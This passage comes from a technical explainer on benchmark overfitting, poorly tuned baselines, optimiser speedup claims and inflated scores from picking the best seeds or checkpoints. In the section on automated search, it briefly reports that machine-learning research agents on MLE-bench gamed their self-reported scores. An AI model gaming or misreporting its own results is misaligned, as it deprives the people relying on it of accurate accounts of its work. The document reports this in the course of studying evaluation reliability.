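| CIFAR-10: best model | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 | 0.45 |
| ImageNet: Fisher vectors | 35.1% | 24.1% | 11.0 | 0.32 |
| ImageNet: AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet: ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 | 0.34 |
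| ImageNet: best model | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 | 0.36 |

On CIFAR-10, the new test images are harder by nearly the same amount for the weakest classifier and the best, so newer models show no sign of having overfitted more. On ImageNet, the added difficulty rises slightly from the weakest model to the best, enough to lower the best model's accuracy by a little over one point. This could be mild overfitting, but it would also happen if the new images varied more in difficulty than the original ones.

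Recht and colleagues acknowledge that overfitting could have inflated every model's score by about the same amount, which would not show up in these comparisons. Detecting it would take fresh data from exactly the original population. MNIST comes closer to having such data, because researchers recovered "lost" digits that almost nobody had used, and they found no overfitting on them.

Recht and colleagues also found direct evidence that the choice of images matters. For each ImageNet photograph, they recorded the selection frequency, which is the share of crowd workers who agreed that the photograph showed the named object. Their main test set matched the selection frequencies of the original images, and average accuracy on it was 11.8 points lower than on the original set. Accuracy was only 3.2 points lower on a second set, made from images that at least 70% of workers had selected, and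 2.1 points higher on a third, made from the ten most-selected images in each class. All three sets were new to the models, so overfitting cannot explain the 14-point difference between the first and third.

Noise in the selection frequencies caused most of the accuracy drop on the set meant to match the original, according to *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020). With only about ten workers judging each image, some poor images got high selection frequencies by luck. The unfiltered Flickr photographs included more poor images than ImageNet did, so a new image was usually harder than an ImageNet image with the same measured selection frequency. When 40 workers judged each image, the average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the new ones. After correcting for this bias, Engstrom and colleagues could not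 explain 3.6 ± 1.5 points of the 11.7-point drop.

Those 3.6 points are not necessarily due to overfitting either. *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024) attributes part of the drop to photographs that show several objects, where a model can name one correctly and still be marked wrong.

*Fixing the train-test resolution discrepancy* (2020) makes a narrower claim of overfitting by comparing models with equal scores on the old ImageNet images. Of two such models, FixResNeXt-101 beat EfficientNet-B3 by 0.7 points on the new images. This gap could be chance, because its 95% interval is about ±0.8 points if exactly one of the two models is right on 15% of the images, a typical figure for ImageNet models. Even a real gap might only mean that FixResNeXt-101 copes better with harder images.

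### Public and private scores on Kaggle

Newly collected test images may be harder than the old ones, but the public and private parts of a Kaggle test set should normally be equally hard. Roelofs and colleagues studied 120 Kaggle competitions, all of them classification contests with at least 1,000 submissions.

"A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning" looks most closely at the 34 competitions scored by accuracy. It plots the private score of every submission against its public score, then does the same for the top tenth by public score, where overfitting should be worst. It also calculates how often a random division of the test set would produce gaps between the two scores as large as the observed ones.

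In all but one of the 34 competitions, public and private scores rose together almost one for one. The largest competition had 35,247 submissions and showed little sign of overfitting, even in the top tenth of submissions. In a contest to predict insurance purchases, the top tenth had public scores about one point higher than their private scores. In a speech-recognition contest, the private scores were higher by about the same amount.

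The third analysis did find signs of mild overfitting. In most of the four largest competitions, large gaps were more common than chance would predict, and more common in the top tenth than among teams' first submissions. However, the insurance contest had almost 200,000 test examples, enough to make even a tiny gap statistically significant. Many teams also used the same software, so chance could have pushed their scores in the same direction.

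Five competitions had unusually large average gaps. One was the robot-sensor contest whose public and private parts came from different populations. The other four had very little independent test data:

- One had about 4,000 brain recordings, but from only seven people.
- One had 90 public test examples.
- Two had private test sets of 209 and 100 examples.

On a test set of 100 examples, an accuracy of 80% has a standard error of four points, so a large gap between public and private scores need not mean overfitting. Roelofs and colleagues excluded all five competitions with small test sets as examples of adaptive overfitting and suggested 10,000 examples as a reasonable minimum for a test set. Excluding them makes sense for judging a typical competition, but overfitting should be worst on small test sets.

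The evidence from the other 86 competitions is weaker. These competitions used other measures, and Kaggle had published only their total scores, so Roelofs and colleagues could plot the results but not calculate the role of chance. The researchers did not study regression, where models predict a quantity.

A team can overfit even when the competition as a whole is sound. In a contest to detect Higgs bosons in particle-physics data, Luboš Motl's team led the public leaderboard but finished eighth. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) reports that the team had adjusted its parameters semi-automatically to raise its public score. This tuning produced a sharp peak in the team's results on the public data but not on the private data.

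### Tuning on the test set on purpose

Unlike Kaggle entrants, who cannot tune on the private labels, many researchers choose hyperparameters on the same data they use to report results. The official test labels for ImageNet and for GLUE, a collection of language tasks, are not public, so researchers often use the validation set for both purposes. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, measured how much this raises scores.

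They used five datasets: CIFAR-10, a small artificial relative of MNIST called MNIST-1D, and three GLUE tasks. In RTE a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, in MRPC whether two sentences mean the same, and in CoLA whether a sentence is grammatical. On each dataset they tested eight architectures, with 30 runs per architecture. A run had four steps:

1. Draw a new random split, with validation and test sets of equal size.
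2. Choose 30 hyperparameter settings at random, including the seed, and train a model with each.
3. Pick the model with the best validation score and the model with the best test score.
4. Subtract the first model's test score from the second's.

This took 36,000 trained models. The difference in step 4 can never be negative, because the second model has the highest test score of the 30. A gain in all 40 combinations of architecture and dataset was therefore to be expected, and only its size is informative. Since the validation and test sets are random and equally large, both rules choose equally good models on average, so the average gain is entirely due to luck. As a check, Fregonara and colleagues scored the chosen CIFAR-10 models on the test set that Recht and colleagues had built. The models chosen by validation score averaged 86.16%, and those chosen by test score averaged 86.12%.

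| Dataset | Test examples | Gain from test-set tuning, by architecture | Models that overtook others when only one was tuned on the test set | When all were |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-1D | 736 | 0.72 to 1.56 points | 3 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 11,040 | 0.08 to 0.18 points | 1 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| RTE | 509 | 1.26 to 2.81 points | 5 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| MRPC | 750 | 0.99 to 1.58 points | 5 of 8 | 1 of 8 |
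| CoLA | 1,763 | 0.20 to 0.85 points | 4 of 8 | 1 of 8 |

The gains depend mostly on the size of the test set. On every dataset, the average gain was between about half a standard error and one standard error of a test score. If 30 equally good models made independent errors, the best would score about two standard errors too high. The observed gains were smaller partly because some settings were truly better than others and scored highest on both sets. On CIFAR-10, both rules picked the same model in almost half the runs.

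Tuning a model on the test set gave it a large advantage over rivals tuned on the validation set, and 18 of the 40 models overtook at least one rival this way. When every model was tuned on the test set, all the scores rose by similar amounts and only two models moved up, each passing a neighbour that had led by at most 0.3 points. The top model never changed.

These rankings use averages over 30 runs, while a leaderboard often shows a single run. Within single runs, tuning every model on the test set changed the order of an average of 1.0 of the 28 pairs of models on CIFAR-10 and 3.6 on MRPC. But two runs that both used the validation set differed more, by 2.5 pairs on CIFAR-10 and 7.2 on MRPC.

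The main limit of the experiment is its use of random search. It chooses the 30 settings in a run without looking at any scores, whereas a person or a cleverer search program would use early results to decide what to try next. The experiment therefore measures the luck in picking the best of 30, and gives little evidence about overfitting that builds up over years of work. Fregonara and colleagues also tried 100 settings with one MNIST-1D model and still found a small gain, but they also enlarged the test set to 10,000 examples, which would have reduced the gain. The experiment also gave every model the same number of trials, whereas a team that tried many more settings than its rivals could gain more from luck. Fregonara and colleagues cite an audit which found that one model deliberately tuned on the test set could reach the top ranks of drug-property leaderboards.

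### A competition with 103 public images

*Frame geometry, fascicle extrapolation and leaderboard overfitting in muscle ultrasound* (Kooklan, 2026) shows what can happen when an entrant responds to very small gains on a small test set. Entrants in the Kaggle contest had to produce three measurements of muscle from 309 ultrasound images, 103 public and 206 private. Kooklan's main entry had an average error (lower is better) of 0.239 on the public images and 0.276 on the private ones, and came 69th of 690 teams.

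Kooklan compared how 65 single changes to the entry affected its public and private scores. Of the 29 that moved the public score by at least 0.01, 23 moved the private score in the same direction. Of the 21 that moved the public score by less than 0.003, only 12 did, little better than chance. Of the 20 corrections made late in the contest, only 9 did.

The late corrections that Kooklan kept improved the public score by 0.0092 and worsened the private score by 0.0003. They did almost no harm to the entry but made its public score misleading. They were the best of about 20, so they would probably have seemed to help even if none of the 20 had any real effect.

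They explain only about a quarter of the gap between the two scores. Without them, the entry still scored 0.027 worse on the private images. Another participant's program, which Kooklan ran unchanged, scored 0.034 worse, so the private images may have been harder.

A large change in the public score did not guarantee a change in the same direction in the private score either. Kooklan rejected newer versions of one model because they worsened the public score by 0.014 and 0.009, but the angle measurements from those versions would have improved the private score by 0.012 and 0.005. These figures come from one person's entry, and Kooklan does not propose 0.01 as a general threshold.

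### Why was the damage so small?

One reason is that real progress on the big benchmarks has been large compared with the chance variation in scores. ImageNet accuracy rose by 26 points between AlexNet and the best model that Recht and colleagues tested, while the standard error on its 50,000 test images is about 0.2 points. This explains why the broad order of models survived, but a lead of a few tenths of a point could be due to chance. Researchers have proposed three further explanations.

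**Similar models make similar errors.** Mania, Miller and colleagues compared 66 ImageNet models in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019). On average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images, against 62% if their errors had been independent. Models that fail on the same images also tend to score above or below their true accuracy together, so testing many of them gives fewer independent chances of a lucky score.

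The similarity between models is well established, but its protective effect is harder to prove. Mania and colleagues calculated that ImageNet's test set is large enough to measure the accuracy of about 257,000 models to within one percentage point if the models are fixed in advance, and four times as many after allowing for similarity. Error limits depend on the logarithm of the number of models, so a factor of four tightens them by only about 5%. The number rises to 100 million if models err independently on all images outside a shared easy group. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) calls this assumption difficult to verify. Mania and colleagues agree that it is not exactly true, but they expect real errors to be even more alike, which would strengthen the protection. Even the 100 million figure is too small if developers respond to exact scores, because two rounds of feedback allow more than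 two billion possible models.

A test set with many classes is harder to overfit. Learning that a yes-or-no answer is wrong reveals the right one, but ruling out one of ImageNet's 1,000 labels leaves 999. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (Feldman, Frostig and Hardt, 2019) proves that an attacker with no prior knowledge needs at least about m/2 times as many submissions with m classes as with two for the same gain, as long as the number of submissions is fairly small. A good model helps the attacker narrow the choice, since its top two guesses often include the right label. Even with that help, the paper's best attack on ImageNet gained only about 3 points from 5,000 submissions, while the boosting attack on a two-class test set of the same size would gain about 10.

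This cannot be the whole explanation. A third of the Kaggle competitions that Roelofs and colleagues studied used AUC, normally a measure for two-class problems, and those competitions showed little overfitting too. The three GLUE tasks also have only two classes, and tuning on their test sets barely changed the rankings.

**Developers respond only to clear gains.** Blum and Hardt offered this explanation alongside the Ladder. The Higgs and ultrasound entries fit it, because both entrants acted on small differences and got public scores that did not hold up. But the evidence is indirect, and Recht and colleagues found little in their results to favour this explanation over the alternative that the models were limited in variety.

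### Small test sets and automated search

None of these factors offers much protection when the test set is small. Chance error in measured accuracy is about ten times as large with 500 examples as with 50,000. Test-set reuse should be especially likely to mislead in two-class problems with small test sets and in contests where the leading entries are nearly equal.

The effect of test-set reuse is harder to predict in large automated searches. A program can act on tiny gains that a cautious person would ignore, which removes a protection against overfitting to the test set. But the models it tries may be very similar. Mania and colleagues ran an automated search for CIFAR-10 architectures, and pairs of the resulting models were both right or both wrong on about 97.5% of the images. Accounting for this similarity multiplied the number of models that the test set could safely measure by 10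 to 12.

AI agents that do machine-learning research can search more freely. *AIRA_2* (2026) describes earlier experiments on MLE-bench, which tests agents on machine-learning competitions. Choosing each agent's final submission by its test score instead of its validation score raised the share of medals by 9 to 13 percentage points. *AIRA_2* attributes the gap to repeated use of the validation set and to agents gaming their self-reported scores. The gap probably overstates their effect, because choosing by test score also picks lucky submissions, as in the experiment by Fregonara and colleagues.

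*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) proposes that compression can keep such agents from overfitting. If a short text can describe how to build the agent's final model, the agent could have ended up with only a few different models, and the counting argument behind the Ladder limits how far chance can raise the chosen model's test score above its performance on new data. An agent would lose that protection if it kept the scores of thousands of variants and used them to decide how to combine the variants' predictions, because a full description of the result would then be long.

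## How much of a reported gain comes from a poorly tuned baseline?

A new method's lead over the baseline can be misleading even when no test information leaks and nobody overfits the test set. Researchers often tune the new method carefully but run the baseline at or near its default settings.

Suppose a new image classifier averages 79% accuracy over randomly chosen hyperparameter settings, with a standard deviation of 2 points between settings. The baseline averages 80% with the same spread. A team tries 100 settings of the new classifier and keeps the best, which should be about 2.5 standard deviations above average, or 84%. It runs the baseline once, at its default settings, gets 80%, and reports a gain of four points. If it had also tried 100 settings of the baseline, the best would have reached about 85%, one point above the new classifier.

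Fresh test data would not reveal this error. If the validation set is large, the chosen settings really are better, so the two programs would still score about 84% and 80% on new images. The comparison is accurate for the two programs the team ran but wrong about which method is better.

### Why weak baselines persist

Researchers spend months adjusting a new method, and much of that work is tuning. Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017), in *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, call heavier tuning of the new model "nearly unavoidable". Tuning the baseline as well takes computing time and will most likely shrink the gain that researchers hope to publish. Reviewers may not ask for it. Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019), in *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, observe that recommender-system researchers often need only beat some existing algorithms on one or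 two public datasets and one or two measures.

Authors can copy a baseline's score from an earlier paper or a leaderboard instead of running the baseline themselves, but they then copy any error in the score too. If the baseline in the example enters a leaderboard at 80%, later methods that reach 82% or 83% look like progress, although a well-tuned baseline would beat them all. Later papers may then drop the old baseline and compare new methods only with each other, so nobody discovers the mistake.

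### Three fields re-examined

Melis and colleagues compared the LSTM, a 1997 design used for language models, with two designs from 2016, the Recurrent Highway Network and NAS. An automated search had produced NAS. They used an automatic tuner to search for the best settings for each design, running about 1,500 trials for one LSTM. The table shows each design's perplexity on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of text. A perplexity of 60 means the model is as uncertain about the next word as if it were choosing among 60 equally likely words, so lower is better.

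| Design | Best earlier result at a similar size | After automatic tuning |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 69.0 | 58.3 |
| Recurrent Highway Network | 65.4 | 62.2 |
| NAS | 64.0 | 59.7 |

The LSTM, the oldest design, moved from last to first because it gained the most from tuning. However, the tuning covered LSTMs with one, two and four layers but NAS with only one. The one-layer LSTM scored 59.5, about the same as NAS. On a second collection, Wikitext-2, the one-layer LSTM did clearly better than NAS (65.9 against 69.8), and on a third the larger models were nearly equal. The results are therefore better evidence that the newer designs brought no improvement than they are that the LSTM was the best. *Regularizing and Optimizing LSTM Language Models* (2017) independently found that a well-tuned plain LSTM beat the newer designs.

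Metric learning trains a network to place similar images close together, so that a program can find other photographs of the same species of bird, for example. Many papers reported that their methods were more than twice as accurate as the contrastive loss, a training objective from 2006. Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2020), in *A Metric Learning Reality Check*, retested it alongside 13 other methods. They gave each method the same network and 50 rounds of automatic tuning, then averaged ten training runs. On bird photographs, the contrastive loss ranked an image of the right species first 68.1% of the time, more often than any other method. The best newer methods beat it by 3.7 points on cars and 3.1 points on products.

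Some of the low scores for the old methods seem to come from a 2016 paper. Its implementation of the contrastive loss used only half as many pairs as there were images in a batch, so a batch of 32 images supplied 16 of its 496 possible pairs. The paper also ran another old method, the triplet loss, with the margin hyperparameter set to 1, when the best value is usually around 0.1. Most later authors cited the resulting scores instead of running the old methods themselves.

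The comparisons had other faults besides poor tuning. One widely cited paper used a network that scored 48.7% on the bird dataset before any metric learning, while the competing methods had used one that scored 41.1%. Most papers also chose checkpoints by test score. Musgrave and colleagues corrected all these faults together, so their results do not show how much of the gain that disappeared had come from poor tuning alone.

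Some later papers use stricter comparisons. *Realigned Softmax Warping for Deep Metric Learning* (2024) gives every method 50 rounds of tuning. *Potential Field Based Deep Metric Learning* (2024) follows a protocol that fixes the network and training settings. It reports gains of 7.4% on cars and 4.8% on birds over MultiSimilarity, which it describes as the best earlier method based on pairs of images. But in Musgrave and colleagues' results, the contrastive loss, which also uses pairs, beat MultiSimilarity on birds, so the gain over the strongest earlier method is probably smaller.

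Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues found 18 papers at four leading conferences that used neural networks to produce lists of recommendations, and could reproduce the results of seven. They then tried 35 settings for each of several simple baselines, such as recommending what similar users liked, and ran the neural methods with the settings their papers reported as best. Six of the seven neural methods did not consistently beat the tuned baselines.

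One of the six, Collaborative Memory Networks, put the right item in its top five 80.7% of the time on a dataset of scientific articles, compared with 82.1% for recommending what similar users liked. On a dataset of product reviews, its rate was 42.0%, compared with 54.3% for showing everyone the same popular items. The seventh method, Mult-VAE, beat the simple baselines by 10% to 20%. A carefully tuned linear model from 2011 nearly matched it on the main measure of ranking quality (0.3745 against 0.3756 for Mult-VAE), though Mult-VAE found slightly more of the relevant items.

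A larger follow-up, *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* (Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues, 2019), found that simple methods could outperform 11 of 12 reproducible neural methods. Researchers have continued to re-examine old baselines. The survey *Reproducibility in Recommender Systems* (2026) lists a 2024 replication study of BPR, one of the field's most common baselines.

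Researchers tend to re-examine fields they already suspect, so these results don't show how much weak baselines distort the average paper.

### Faster optimisers for language models

The same problem appeared in research on training large language models. Papers on new optimisers, the training algorithms that AlgoPerf compares, often claimed speedups of 1.4 to 2 times over AdamW, the standard optimiser. A speedup of 2 times means that AdamW would need twice as much training to reach the same loss, a measure of prediction error.

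In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) traced many of the larger claimed speedups over AdamW to poor tuning of AdamW itself. Several papers had taken their AdamW settings from the published GPT-3 recipe, including a peak learning rate of 0.0006. Changing the learning rate alone made AdamW up to twice as fast for a model with 100 million parameters. The best rate for the study's own 130-million-parameter model was 0.008, about 13 times the GPT-3 value.

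The researchers tuned eleven optimisers, including AdamW, in three phases:

1. On six combinations of model size and amount of data, they changed one hyperparameter at a time and tried every value on a fixed list. They kept a new value if it lowered the validation loss by more than 0.003, and continued until no change helped.
2. For each optimiser, they identified the hyperparameters whose best values changed with scale, and retuned only those on six larger combinations.
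3. They fitted the formula h = αN^(−A)D^(−B) + β to the twelve best values of each of these hyperparameters, where N is the number of parameters and D the amount of data. They used it to predict settings for models with 1.2 billion parameters.

In one example from the first phase, a longer warm-up (the initial period in which the learning rate rises) and a smaller batch lowered AdamW's loss from 3.298 to 3.263.

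Wen and colleagues measured speedup by fitting a curve relating AdamW's loss to the amount of training data. If a new optimiser reaches a certain loss after 10 billion tokens (pieces of text) and AdamW's curve reaches it at 13 billion, the speedup is 1.3. The table compares some of the claims with Wen and colleagues' results.

| Optimiser | Claimed speedup | Measured, up to 520 million parameters | Measured, 1.2 billion parameters |
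|---|---|---|---|
| Sophia | 2 | None of significance | Not tested |
| MARS and Cautious AdamW | 2 | Below 1.2 on average | Not tested |
| SOAP | 1.4 | About 1.3, at most 1.4 | About 1.1 |
| Muon | 2 | About 1.3, at most 1.4 | About 1.1 |

SOAP's developers had tuned AdamW separately, and their claimed speedup was the closest to the measured one. Sophia's developers had also tuned AdamW's learning rate, but their software did not fully shuffle the training data, which lowered the best rate for AdamW. At 1.2 billion parameters, the remaining speedup no longer improved results on other tasks. With the most training data, AdamW averaged 67.2% on ten benchmarks and Muon averaged 67.0%.

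### Why settings do not transfer

Giving every optimiser the same settings favours the one those settings were originally chosen for. Wen and colleagues found that the best weight decay, which controls how strongly training shrinks the parameters, was about 0.1 for AdamW and 0.6 for a similar optimiser called Lion.

One reason is that hyperparameters interact. In AdamW, the shrinkage at each step is the learning rate multiplied by the weight decay, so an optimiser that needs a lower learning rate may need a higher weight decay to compensate. *Factored One-sided Adam-Moment for Practical and Scalable SOAP* (2026) tuned seven optimisers on a 124-million-parameter model, and the resulting settings fit this pattern. The best learning rates ranged from 0.00044 to 0.333, a factor of about 750, and the best weight decays from 0.0056 to 3.16, a factor of about 560, but the product of the two ranged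 only from 0.0006 to 0.0019. Using the same learning rate or the same weight decay for all seven would have badly handicapped some of them.

Part of the drop to 1.1 may also arise because the best settings change with model size. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) reports that Muon, SOAP and a related optimiser, Shampoo, kept a speedup of about 1.4 from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters, but only when the learning rate and weight decay both followed suitable rules as the models grew. Wen and colleagues retuned only Muon's learning rate for larger models, and at 1.2 billion parameters they checked their predicted settings with a full search only for AdamW. But in *Factored One-sided Adam-Moment for Practical and Scalable SOAP*, Muon's best weight decay fell by two-thirds between 124 million and 760 million parameters.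 The 1.1 may therefore understate the speedup from a fully tuned Muon, though the two speedup studies also used different batch sizes. Both found speedups well below 2.

### Comparing before training ends

The learning rate usually falls towards zero at the end of training. Large steps let a model improve quickly at first but also make it overshoot good parameter values, and the smaller steps at the end correct much of this. The final drop in loss differs between optimisers and settings, so a run that is behind halfway through can finish ahead. Wen and colleagues saw loss curves cross more than once as the learning rate fell. They also found that changing only the weight decay could make the loss fall faster early on but level off at a higher value.

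Stopping a long training run halfway is different from completing a run half as long. Halfway through a 20-billion-token run, the learning rate may still be high, while a run planned for 10 billion tokens has already lowered it by that point. A fair comparison of optimisers at 10 billion tokens therefore needs a separate run of that length for each optimiser, with settings chosen for that run.

### Three cases from 2026

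The choice of baseline can matter even more when AI agents write and improve the programs. In *AutoTuneBench*, Chen (2026) had language models speed up kernels, small programs that run calculations on graphics processors. The best version of one kernel ran 10.6 times as fast as a naive first draft, but only 2.03 times as fast as the proper baseline the search started from. The larger figure mostly reflects how slow the draft was, since the proper baseline was already about five times as fast as the draft.

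*When Tabular Foundation Models Transfer Across Modalities* (Lafrance, 2026) reports a similar correction to its own results. Tabular foundation models are networks trained on many tables so that they can make predictions for a new one without further training. Lafrance used one to classify images, sound, text and other data after converting them to lists of numbers. An early comparison with an untuned linear classifier showed gains of 41 percentage points on three audio datasets. These gains disappeared when Lafrance added XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, with 50 rounds of tuning. XGBoost is also more flexible than a linear classifier, so tuning may not account for the whole change. In the final comparison, the new method made little difference on 30 of 35 datasets and gained an average of 12.6 points on the other five.

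In a third case, the new model's lead shrank but did not disappear. An earlier study had reported that TabICL v2, a tabular foundation model, scored 9.23 points higher in PR-AUC than XGBoost when predicting which customers of an online shop would leave. PR-AUC summarises how well a model finds members of a rare class without too many false alarms. The study had run XGBoost at its default settings.

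Polas (2026), in *Tabular Foundation Models vs Tuned Gradient Boosting for Telecom Churn*, repeated the comparison with different data splits and without duplicate records. TabICL v2 led the default XGBoost by 6.1 points. Polas then tuned three tree-based methods with 25 to 40 trials each. TabICL v2 still won on all five splits, but its lead over the best tuned method, CatBoost, was 4.0 points, about a third smaller. Most of that reduction came from tuning, and a little came from changing the baseline, since tuned XGBoost was 0.4 points behind CatBoost.

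More tuning would probably not have closed the rest of the gap. On three other datasets, Polas gave two of the tree-based methods 200 trials each, and the expected profit from using the best model changed by less than 1%. A newer foundation model, TabPFN-3.5, produced significantly more expected profit than all three tuned methods on two of five telecom datasets, and no tuned method was significantly better than it on any of the five.

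Some benchmarks now show the effect of tuning directly. *Beyond IID* (2026), which covers 142 tabular datasets, reports traditional models both at their defaults and after tuning and combining several versions. Foundation models generally did best on small datasets, while traditional models generally did best on very large ones and on those where the test set contained groups absent from the training data, such as new hospitals. The result for large datasets is harder to interpret because two of the three foundation models did not run on the largest ones, so the benchmark gave them the score of an untuned random forest.

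### The expected-best-score curve

A comparison at one tuning budget may not hold at another. In *Show Your Work*, Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019) proposed reporting the expected score of the best of n randomly chosen settings, for every n up to the number actually tried. Researchers can calculate this curve from the search's validation scores without any extra training.

The best of n trials is at most v only if all n are at most v. If P(V ≤ v) is the share of trials that scored v or less, that has probability P(V ≤ v)ⁿ. The expected best score is therefore

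E(n) = Σ v × [P(V ≤ v)ⁿ − P(V < v)ⁿ],

where the sum covers each different score observed. Suppose method A scored 70, 71, 72 and 73 in four trials, and method B scored 60, 66, 74 and 76. For n = 2, the four scores have weights of 1/16, 3/16, 5/16 and 7/16, and B's expected best is (60 + 3 × 66 + 5 × 74 + 7 × 76)/16 = 72.5.

| Trials allowed | Expected best, method A | Expected best, method B |
|---|---|---|
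| 1 | 71.5 | 69.0 |
| 2 | 72.1 | 72.5 |
| 4 | 72.6 | 74.8 |

Method A is better for someone who can run only one trial, and method B is better for anyone who can run more, but a leaderboard would show only the scores, 73 and 76.

Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, proved that this estimate is biased downward. The formula treats the trials as draws with replacement, so it can count the same trial twice. In the example, averaging the best score over the six pairs of different trials avoids the bias and raises B's expected best for n = 2 from 72.5 to 73.7.

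Dodge and colleagues found a real case of such a reversal when they classified film-review sentences into five levels of sentiment. Logistic regression had a higher expected accuracy than a convolutional neural network with fewer than 10 trials, but a lower one with more trials. In another experiment, they compared three ways of representing words, with the budget measured in computing time. The simplest was best for budgets under two hours, a more complex one for budgets between about six hours and a day, and a version that also adjusted the word representations during training for budgets of around ten days.

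### What should "equal" mean?

The same number of trials can require very different amounts of computation. In the sentiment experiment, one trial took about 1.6 seconds for logistic regression and 39 seconds for the neural network, so all 50 trials of logistic regression took about as long as two of the network's. Logistic regression also ran on an ordinary processor, while the network needed a graphics processor.

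Methods also differ in how many hyperparameters they have. With three values to try for each, a method with two hyperparameters has nine combinations, and one with six has 729. A budget of 35 trials covers all nine but less than 5% of the 729. Researchers also know roughly which settings suit a familiar method, so they can search a narrower range. Dodge and colleagues conclude that there may be no simple way to make such a comparison fair.

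The right tuning budget depends on the claim. If the claim is about the best performance each method can reach, researchers should tune every method until further trials stop helping, even if some need more trials than others. If it is about what a user can achieve in a day, they should fix the time and count tuning as part of it, as AlgoPerf's self-tuning rules do. Polas instead compared the methods as people would normally use them, tuning the tree-based methods and leaving the foundation models at their defaults.

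The memory and computation needed for each training step also matter. According to *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026), SOAP needs much more memory than AdamW, while Muon needs less memory but more computation per step. Wen and colleagues measured speedup by the amount of training data, reasoning that good software can keep the extra computation below 10%. An extra 10% per step makes little difference to a speedup of 1.4 but would cancel all the time saved by a speedup of 1.1.

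Unequal tuning budgets do not always spoil a comparison. As Dodge and colleagues point out, if a method with a small budget beats one with a large budget, giving the winner more trials would not change the result. If the method with the larger budget wins, either the method or the budget could be the reason. TabICL v2's win in the customer study is more convincing because it had no tuning.

Even a published tuning budget may not match the tuning that the software did. *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* (2026) reran a recommender benchmark whose tuning grids listed several learning rates. The tuning program ignored these rates and trained every version at the default rate, so many of the supposed trials were repeats of the same run.

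## How do selected checkpoints, seeds and submissions inflate scores?

A method can also lead because its developers reported a lucky run. Suppose a team trains an image classifier with ten different seeds and gets accuracies from 79.6% to 80.4%. If the team reports 80.4%, the score is real, but anyone who retrains the classifier should expect about 80%. A team inflates its score in the same way when it keeps the best checkpoint of a run, or submits several versions and publishes only the top score.

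### The best of k equal models

Assume that k models are equally good, and that each measured score is the true accuracy μ plus independent normal noise with standard deviation σ. By the same reasoning as for the expected-best-score curve, the best score is below x with probability Φ((x − μ)/σ)ᵏ. The expected best score is therefore μ + σmₖ, where

mₖ = ∫ z · kφ(z)Φ(z)ᵏ⁻¹ dz

is the expected largest of k standard normal draws, and φ is the normal density. The table uses σ = 0.25 points, a typical spread between seeds for a small image classifier.

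| Scores to choose from | mₖ | Expected gain at σ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.14 points |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.29 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.38 points |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.63 points |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.81 points |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 0.96 points |

The gain grows slowly because it can never exceed σ√(2 ln k). To see this, let M be the largest of the k noise terms. For any t > 0,

exp(t E[M]) ≤ E[exp(tM)] ≤ k exp(t²σ²/2),

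since exp(tM) is at most the sum of the k separate exponentials. Taking logarithms gives E[M] ≤ (ln k)/t + tσ²/2, and t = √(2 ln k)/σ makes the right-hand side smallest. The argument does not require independent noise, so the limit also holds for correlated scores.

If two teams each report the best of ten runs and their methods are equally noisy, the gains from selection cancel. If one team reports the best of 100 and the other trains once, the first team gets a lead of 0.63 points from selection alone. A noisier method also gains more from the same number of runs, so picking the best of ten favours an unstable method over a steady one with the same average.

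Some of the spread in scores between runs may reflect real differences in model quality. If one seed produces a model that does better on new images in general, a company that deploys that model keeps the improvement. But that model's score still overstates how well the method typically performs, because another seed will usually produce an ordinary model.

### Why checkpoints gain less than seeds

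Checkpoints of one run are not independent attempts. Each one starts from the parameters of the one before, so they tend to get the same images right. If any two checkpoints have scores with correlation ρ, we can write each score's noise as a part that all the checkpoints share plus a separate part with standard deviation σ√(1 − ρ). The shared part raises or lowers every score together and cannot affect which checkpoint wins. The expected gain is therefore

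σ√(1 − ρ) mₖ.

If scores have a standard deviation of 0.25 points and the checkpoints' scores have a correlation of 0.9, picking the best of ten checkpoints raises the reported score by 0.12 points on average, compared with 0.38 for the best of ten independent runs.

Real checkpoints are less uniform than this. Early ones are usually worse and rarely score highest, while late ones become almost identical as the learning rate approaches zero. A run that saves 90 checkpoints may therefore offer only a few chances of a lucky score. Roth's experiments on tabular data fit this pattern, since using the test score to decide when to stop training added less to the score than picking the best of ten seeds.

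Keeping the best checkpoint can also improve the model, for example when later checkpoints have started to memorise the training examples. Choosing the checkpoint on a separate validation set keeps this benefit without inflating the test score.

### Choosing on the split that is reported

Well-known projects have used one split for both purposes. Fregonara and colleagues list several:

- The official PyTorch training example scores the model on ImageNet's validation set after every epoch (one pass through the training data) and keeps the best checkpoint. Researchers normally report accuracy on that same set.
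- The developers of BERT, a language model from Google, searched for "the model that performs best on the development set", another name for the validation set. For the smaller GLUE tasks they also tried several random restarts and kept the best.
- RoBERTa, Facebook's later version of BERT, keeps the checkpoint with the highest validation accuracy and reports results on the same split.
- The programs for three image models, DeiT, BEiT and MAE, label ImageNet's validation set "test" in their own output.

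BERT's main GLUE results came from the benchmark's server, which scores predictions against hidden labels. Choosing models by their development-set scores could therefore inflate those scores but not the main results.

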